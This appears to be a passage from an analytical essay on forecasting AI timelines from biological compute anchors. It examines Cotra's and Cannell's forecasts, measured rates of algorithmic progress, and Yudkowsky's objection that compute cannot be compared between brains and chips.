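The figure for PaLM, a Google language model, comes from Epoch AI's 2022 summary. The last three are also Epoch AI estimates, but they are second-hand, taken from an answer by the chatbot Claude that a critic of Alexander's essay quoted in 2026. There seem to be no public estimates for newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

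AI training therefore passed the compute of a human lifetime in 2020, 2022 or 2023, depending on how the brain's operations are counted. The counting method makes no difference to the comparison with evolution, because a run of 10^26 FLOP equals only about ten seconds of the nervous activity in Cotra's estimate.

Cotra used a similar comparison in 2020 to argue that evolution is a poor guide to how much compute training needs. AlphaStar's training run used less compute than one second of evolution, so if training and evolution were equally efficient, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. The argument is stronger now that models trained with the equivalent of a few seconds of evolution can write programs and hold conversations. Some other human ability might still take far more compute to reproduce.

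### Cannell's forecast

Cannell extended the trend in training compute and estimated when it would reach the level of each animal. On this basis, he expected AI to become roughly as capable as honey bees between 2012 and 2016, ravens between 2016 and 2024, and humans between 2026 and 2032. Allowing for ways the model might fail, he gave a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032.

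The period in which he predicted human-level AI began only in 2026, so it is too early to judge his forecast. But three years earlier, in 2023, GPT-4 had already been trained with about twice the compute he estimated for a human lifetime, and it was not generally as capable as a person.

This doesn't contradict his model as he stated it. He treated the human level as uncertain by about a factor of ten, and thought the chance of AGI would rise gradually as projects moved through and beyond that range. He also expected that some new algorithms might be needed, though he thought hardware was the main constraint: "Ideas are cheap, hardware is not." These allowances make the forecast more sensible but harder to test, since the model can still be right if a project passes 10^25 without producing AGI.

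### What went wrong with Cotra's date

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and she gave it about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030, according to Epoch AI's summary. The lifetime and evolution anchors had little influence on these figures because she gave 65% of the weight to three estimates that combined the brain's processing speed with the amount of data neural networks seem to need. The central values of those three estimates ranged from about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP.

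Alexander thinks Cotra's framework held up well but her forecast date was about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. He relies on a 2025 review in which John Crox used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's later version of her model. Cotra and Davidson had expected *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute, to grow 3.6-fold per year. Crox estimated that it actually grew 10.7-fold per year, with 3.6 times as much real compute and algorithms three times as efficient.

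Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year. On a logarithmic scale, this assumption accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in her model as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years to cover at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one.

Cotra's main evidence for algorithmic progress was a study which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could yet optimise for it directly. Alexander says later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had studied this part of her model least.

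When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI was 2030. Alexander points out that this matches current expectations, but nobody knows yet whether those expectations are correct. A forecast made in 2020 also deserves only limited credit for an answer that depends on growth rates measured afterwards.

A reply on LessWrong argued that Alexander was too generous. Its author had two main objections:

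- Much of the recent progress came from *test-time compute*, which means letting a model do more computation while it works on an answer. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used only a few times as much as GPT-4. The critic sees this as the kind of change in method that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had said would make Cotra's approach fail. Alexander considers it too small a change for that.
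- Averaging several guesses helps only if the guesses are sensible. Multiplying five numbers that are each off by a factor of two typically gives an error of about a factor of five, but one meaningless number can spoil the whole result. The critic thought that counting nematodes was a sign of this. Alexander had answered that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. For the critic, this didn't restore trust in the method that had produced them.

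A commenter partly defended Cotra on the first point. They said test-time compute soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace the many orders of magnitude that came from larger training runs.

The critic is right that counts of training compute leave something out. GPT-5 used at most half as much training compute as GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, according to the figures quoted in the reply. Alexander's account implies much the same, since he also attributes most of Cotra's error to something other than compute. He and the critic disagree mainly about whether whatever else contributed was a steady trend that a forecaster could have measured.

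Algorithmic progress affects Cannell's forecast too, because P doesn't include it. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, one FLOP in 2026 would achieve as much as about 700 in 2020. That improvement would be larger than the difference between a raven's P and a human's, which is a factor of 500 in his table.

One defence is that more compute itself leads to better algorithms. Ahuja and Schmidt report a similar argument by Carl Shulman and another commenter, who say researchers find the best methods for a given amount of compute fairly soon after they get it. If so, we could still use hardware to predict roughly when each level of ability will arrive. But 10^25 FLOP would not correspond to a fixed level of ability, because the same amount of compute would produce more ability each year.

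### What passing the lifetime figure has shown

Training runs since 2022 rule out the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, in which transformative AI arrives as soon as a training run matches one brain's compute. PaLM passed Cotra's estimate of 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and GPT-4.5 used about a hundred times that much in 2025. She expected transformative AI to raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, and no such rise has occurred.

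No training run with a public compute estimate has yet tested her adjusted version, which has a median of about 10^28. The largest such run used around a hundredth of that amount. At the 3.6-fold annual growth in real compute that Crox reports, a hundredfold increase takes about three and a half years, so training runs could reach 10^28 before Cannell's window ends in 2032.

The same runs give Cannell some support. He expected language models to approach the ability of the human language areas, whose lifetime compute he put at 10^24 operations, within a few years of 2024, and models trained with about that much compute do handle language very well. But they learned from far more text than a person ever sees, and training methods were improving at the same time. Their success shows that about a lifetime's worth of compute can be enough for fluent language, but it doesn't show that the amount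 of compute made the difference.

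## Whether a shared account of learning justifies comparing compute

Even if brains and networks both approximate Bayesian inference, equal compute need not make them about equally capable. Cannell has to assume that it does in order to put a raven and a language model in the same table. The assumption fails as a general rule because Bayes' rule determines what a learner should conclude from its data, but not how much computation it needs to reach that conclusion.

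### The same answer at different costs

*Linear regression* predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Suppose a learner has to estimate 1,000 weights from 10,000 observations, with a bell-curve prior and Gaussian noise. The posterior is then a bell curve in 1,000 dimensions, and three methods from earlier sections can find all or part of it:

| Method | Multiplications | Result |
|---|---|---|
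| Exact formula | 10^10 | Mean and all variances and correlations |
| 100 passes of gradient descent | 2 × 10^9 | Mean only |
| A million steps of a Langevin sampler | 2 × 10^13 | Approximate mean, variances and correlations |

The exact formula multiplies every input by every other input for each observation, which takes 10,000 × 1,000², or 10^10, multiplications. Solving the resulting equations adds about a tenth as many. Each pass of gradient descent takes 10^7 multiplications to compute the predictions and another 10^7 to compute the slopes, and a hundred passes are enough if the inputs aren't strongly correlated. The sampler makes a full pass for every step, so it does 10,000 times as much arithmetic as gradient descent, and its estimate of the mean is no better.

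The ratio of compute between even two of these methods depends on the number of weights. With d weights, the exact formula takes d/200 times as many multiplications as 100 passes of gradient descent. That is half as many for 100 weights, five times as many for 1,000, and 5,000 times as many for a million.

If anything, the Bayesian premise supports comparing learners by their data rather than their compute. A posterior depends on the prior, the likelihood and the observations, not on compute. Compute matters because real learners only approximate the posterior, and how close a given amount of compute gets them depends on their method.

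### Approximation can be hard too

In general, approximate learners can't avoid the largest compute requirements by skipping most of the work, as a puzzle shows.

Suppose there are 100 switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and a list of rules such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 12 is on". The puzzle is whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every such list, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Trying every setting would take about 10^30 checks.

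We can add a master switch, also equally likely to be on or off, and tell a Bayesian learner that either the master switch and all the others are on, or the master switch is off and the others obey the rules. If k settings of the other switches obey the rules, k + 1 possibilities are equally probable, and the master switch is on in one of them. Its probability of being on is therefore 1/(k + 1), which is 1 if no setting obeys the rules and at most 1/2 otherwise. A learner that could estimate this probability to within 0.2 would have solved the puzzle, so even crude approximate inference is at least as hard as the puzzle.

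So no brain or computer can approximate Bayesian inference quickly for every prior and likelihood, unless the puzzle is much easier than it looks. A practical learner has to rely on special structure in its problems. For instance, if each rule concerned only two neighbouring switches, a learner could work along the row, keeping one running count for "on" and one for "off", and finish in about 400 operations instead of 10^30.

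Two learners can therefore both be approximately Bayesian but exploit different structure and need very different amounts of compute. The puzzle concerns the worst cases, and the problems that animals and language models face may be much easier. Brains and networks may still need similar amounts of compute, but we can't infer that from both being approximately Bayesian.

### How fast the cost of an ability falls

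AI research provides more direct evidence. Khan and Rue's derivation covers the optimizers that engineers used in 2012 as well as those they use now, so if it shows that training is Bayesian, training was already Bayesian in 2012. The compute needed for a given result has fallen a great deal since then.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares four estimates of how fast it falls. The table converts them all to yearly factors:

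| What the estimate measures | Fall per year | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model that gets a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| The part of the gains in training language models that doesn't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | not given |

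Tadepalli combines them into a central estimate of about 2.5-fold per year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, and puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold per year. If both figures are right, better algorithms account for 30% to 53% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Cannell's P does not include the contribution of better algorithms.

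Compounded over six years, the lowest rate in the table makes each operation less than twice as productive, while the highest makes it more than 1,000 times as productive.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) explains why the last row is so much lower than the others. An earlier analysis had found that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. The improvements they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10, and they estimated from other research that the rest would add less than another factor of 10.

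Most of the remaining gain seems to come from improvements that help more at larger scales. An LSTM, an older type of network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest compute budgets of 2017 or 2023 is risky because the networks tested had at most 29 million weights. But in the extrapolation to 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the explained gains, again on a logarithmic scale.

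This makes the rate of progress depend on the starting point. Suppose a transformer's advantage over an LSTM doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and that compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the figure Gundlach and colleagues use. The advantage then grows by about 50% a year, even if nobody invents anything and algorithmic progress measured against the previous year's transformer is zero.

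If there is no fixed ratio between the compute of two kinds of artificial network, there is little reason to expect one between networks and brains. A conversion that worked for a honey bee could be badly wrong for a person, whose brain performs 100 million times as many operations by Cannell's count.

Ranking recent AI systems by training compute can also put them in the wrong order of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5, at a high setting, scored 2.65. The gap is about a year of progress by the leading models, although the estimates quoted in the previous section imply that GPT-5 took at most half as much compute to train.

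Part of GPT-5's lead probably comes from test-time compute, which P doesn't count either. The scale also simplifies by treating ability as one number. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding test, and worse on a test that used images, than their overall score predicted.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against such comparisons in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). His central objection is that "the resource gets consumed differently". A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. Yudkowsky thinks we would say the same about compute if we knew how brains and future AI systems used it.

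A rough calculation shows how much the choice of resource matters. At 10 watts, the figure Cannell uses, a brain consumes 10^10 joules in 10^9 seconds. Nvidia's A100 chip performs at most about 2.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, so a training run of 10^25 operations takes at least 4 × 10^12 joules. That run equals one human lifetime by compute and at least 400 by energy.

The comparison with energy doesn't settle whether compute can be compared, because compute is more closely connected to learning than energy is. A less efficient chip uses more energy to run the same training program without improving the trained network. But extra operations can also fail to improve the result, as the regression example showed. Yudkowsky's objection therefore works against anyone who assumes that compute is comparable without giving a reason.

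Yudkowsky thinks the date of human-level AI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they would need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available hardware, but he thinks they know almost nothing about how much is needed. He also expects a skilled designer to need less compute than a brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times per second, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine often can't imitate a fast serial one. For example, a ring of 30 neurons might produce a steady rhythm that a program could calculate with a single sine function.

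Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from the history of AI. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given task every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, if so, someone could match GPT-2, a 2019 transformer, with pre-2017 methods and only about twice the compute. The later experiments support his doubt. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2017 compute budgets, an LSTM would already have needed about 77 times as much compute as a transformer.

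His expectation that AI would advance by using compute in an entirely different way has been less accurate so far. Alexander notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the scaling laws, which relate a network's performance to its size, data and compute, had mostly held by 2026. Compute has therefore remained a useful predictor within one family of designs, but Cannell needs a stronger claim to compare networks with brains.

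### Whether competition makes learners equally efficient

Cannell's strongest reply is that evolution weeds out wasteful brains, and the market does the same to wasteful AI systems. The sampler in the regression example would not survive this competition. If both kinds of learner end up close to the best possible efficiency, their compute is comparable whatever methods they use.

This argument requires brains and neural networks to be about equally close to the limit of efficiency. Pressure to be efficient doesn't ensure that alone, because the most efficient design available can still be far from the limit. Companies already had strong reasons to save compute in 2020, yet if Tadepalli's central estimate held from then until 2026, the methods of 2020 needed about 240 times as much compute as those of 2026.

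Evolution has had much longer to improve brains, but under different constraints. A longer childhood raises the risk that an animal dies before it reproduces, and a larger brain needs more food. An AI company can collect more data without either problem. Cannell says that the largest sea mammals face less pressure to keep their brains small, because a brain adds little to the energy needs of such a large body. This may help explain the pilot whale's awkward place in his ranking, but it also means that efficiency varies between the animals he ranks.

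Cannell's argument from the brain's 10 watts is about energy efficiency. He thinks the brain is close to the practical limit on how many operations it can perform with that power, while Yudkowsky says it is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. They disagree partly because they use different limits, and the practical minimum energy for switching is well above the theoretical one. Neither comparison shows how much a brain learns from each operation.

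To make his case, Cannell would need to compare brain areas and networks that learn the same task from similar data. He would have to choose the systems beforehand and show that the ratio of their compute at equal ability stays roughly constant across several tasks and sizes. He comes closest when he ranks CLIP, an image-recognition system from OpenAI, between the visual cortex of an owl monkey and that of a person. By his figures, CLIP processed 400 million images 32 times each, at about 10^11 operations per image. The total is 1.3 × 10^21 operations, close to his estimate of about 10^21 for the monkey. But his figure for the person is about 1,000 times the monkey's, so the ranking is consistent with a wide range of compute. Cannell also thinks that classifying images occupies only about a tenth of the neurons involved in vision.

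Yudkowsky's case also lacks direct evidence about brains. The history of AI shows that different artificial designs need very different amounts of compute, but it doesn't show where the brain lies among them. Researchers could find out by identifying the brain's learning algorithm and running it on a computer. An AI system that matched people across most tasks after training with far less compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime would also be strong evidence for his case.

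### What belongs in the count

Even if brains and networks were equally efficient, someone would have to decide which operations to include.

A published training figure normally covers only the final run. By one rough estimate, the experiments and failed runs behind a new AI system take 10 to 100 times as much compute as the final run, though they sometimes take less than the final run when researchers test ideas on small models first. Including 10 to 100 times as much compute would raise GPT-4's figure from 2 × 10^25 operations to about 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27.

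Evolution is the biological counterpart of the engineers' search for a training program. Counting failed training runs but not evolution, or the reverse, would overstate the relative compute of the side whose search is counted. Leaving out both searches is consistent, but it ignores how much each search contributed to later learning. Evolution produced a newborn brain, while the engineers produced a training program that starts from random weights.

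People who want to compare AI with the *best* humans face a similar choice. Tens of thousands of children have attended full-time schools for the board game Go, but only a few people have become world champions. If each student counts as one of Cannell's lifetimes, 10,000 students use 10^29 operations in total. An AI company can get a champion from one run of a program that already works, then copy that champion as often as it likes.

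Including the unsuccessful students makes sense for estimating what it takes a society to produce a champion, but not for estimating how much computation a champion's brain needed to learn Go, because the other students' brains did none of that learning. A champion's lifetime computation is also too high an estimate, since the same brain learned to walk, talk and cook. The comparison should use the same standard on both sides, so an average person's lifetime is the wrong measure for a system that has to beat the world champion.

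A brain learns and acts at the same time, whereas engineers can separate training a network from running it afterwards, which they also call inference, though in a different sense from Bayesian inference. Cannell's figure of 10^25 operations includes everything a person's brain did by the age of 30, even activity that taught it nothing. A network's training figure excludes all its later use, which can require just as many operations. A model with 10^11 weights performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning needs 2 × 10^15 operations, and five billion such answers would need 10^25.

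Copying complicates the count further, because a trained model can be duplicated while each person has to learn from the beginning. If a company trains a model with 10^25 operations and runs a million copies, the training comes to 10^19 operations per copy. Dividing by the number of copies makes sense when asking how much training compute each of many capable systems requires, but not when asking how much it takes to create one.

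The final problem is how a learner divides its compute between size and data. Cannell's P multiplies the two, so a honey bee that kept learning for three million years would match a human lifetime of learning. He avoids this conclusion by requiring a learner's storage capacity to be roughly proportional to the data it receives. The bee would run out of capacity long before it could learn what a human does.

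Human brains may not meet his condition. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, was trained on about 14 tokens of text per weight by Cannell's figures, and its developers had tried to find the most efficient balance between model size and training data. A human brain has 2 × 10^14 synapses and goes through 10^11 cycles by the age of 30, or one cycle for every 2,000 synapses. If a cycle counts as one token, a learner with the brain's compute and Chinchilla's balance would have about 170 times fewer connections than the brain and see 170 times as much data. The brain's compute would then be an overestimate of what an efficient learner needs.

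There may be good evolutionary reasons for a large brain rather than a longer childhood. But the calculation also depends heavily on what counts as a unit of data. Cannell prefers to count bits, and estimates that a brain receives 10^16 bits and can store 10^15. That is 10 bits of data for each bit of storage, compared with about 4 or 5 for Chinchilla. By this measure, the brain doesn't have too little data, although much of that data is repetitive.

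The rule for balancing network size and training data is also only an empirical estimate. An influential 2020 study recommended a different balance, and researchers later attributed the difference partly to the study's use of small networks. Nobody has measured the best balance for a brain.

### Four conclusions that need different premises

The strongest conclusion someone could draw is that a given amount of compute, such as 10^25 operations, produces the same ability in a brain as in a chip. This would require an agreed way to count operations, and it would require the two to learn equally efficiently at every size, from equally useful data and starting points. The claim that both are approximately Bayesian doesn't establish any of these conditions, because it could be true however many more operations one needed than the other to reach the same ability.

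Compute can still be used to rank learners roughly if they differ more in compute than in efficiency. If their efficiency differs by up to a factor of 1,000, we could still rank a honey bee above a worm, because Cannell's compute figures for them differ by a factor of a million. We couldn't reliably rank a person above a raven, because their figures differ by a factor of only 500.

The ranking also depends on Cannell's premise about evolution, because inherited knowledge could otherwise change the order. The Bayesian premise adds hardly any support. It gives one reason why more computation might improve a learner, but more computation might improve any system that gets better with training, whether or not it is Bayesian. The main evidence for the ranking is the correlation between compute and ability, which doesn't depend on the Bayesian premise.

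An upper bound relies on the brain as proof that a given amount of compute is enough. If a chip could imitate everything relevant in a brain's first 30 years with 10^25 operations, then 10^25 operations are enough for someone who knows what to imitate and can reproduce the newborn brain. The evolution anchor avoids the need to reproduce the newborn brain by including the search that produced it, but it then also has to include a simulated environment. Neither bound depends on the Bayesian premise, since both would hold whatever kind of learning the brain used. They also don't show when anyone will discover how to build such a system.

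At the other extreme, biology might give no useful information about the compute that AI needs. Yudkowsky comes close to this view when he calls the brain "a single not-very-useful data point". The view requires possible designs to differ so much in efficiency, and so unpredictably, that knowing the brain's compute shouldn't change anyone's estimate. But he also confidently predicts that people could build a mind as powerful as ours that performs fewer operations per second than the brain usefully does. This prediction uses biology to set an upper bound on the compute needed to run such a mind. His objection is therefore much stronger against using the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive than against using it as a bound. He could also accept that brains and networks are both approximately Bayesian without changing his view, because two Bayesian learners can differ enormously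 in the compute they use.
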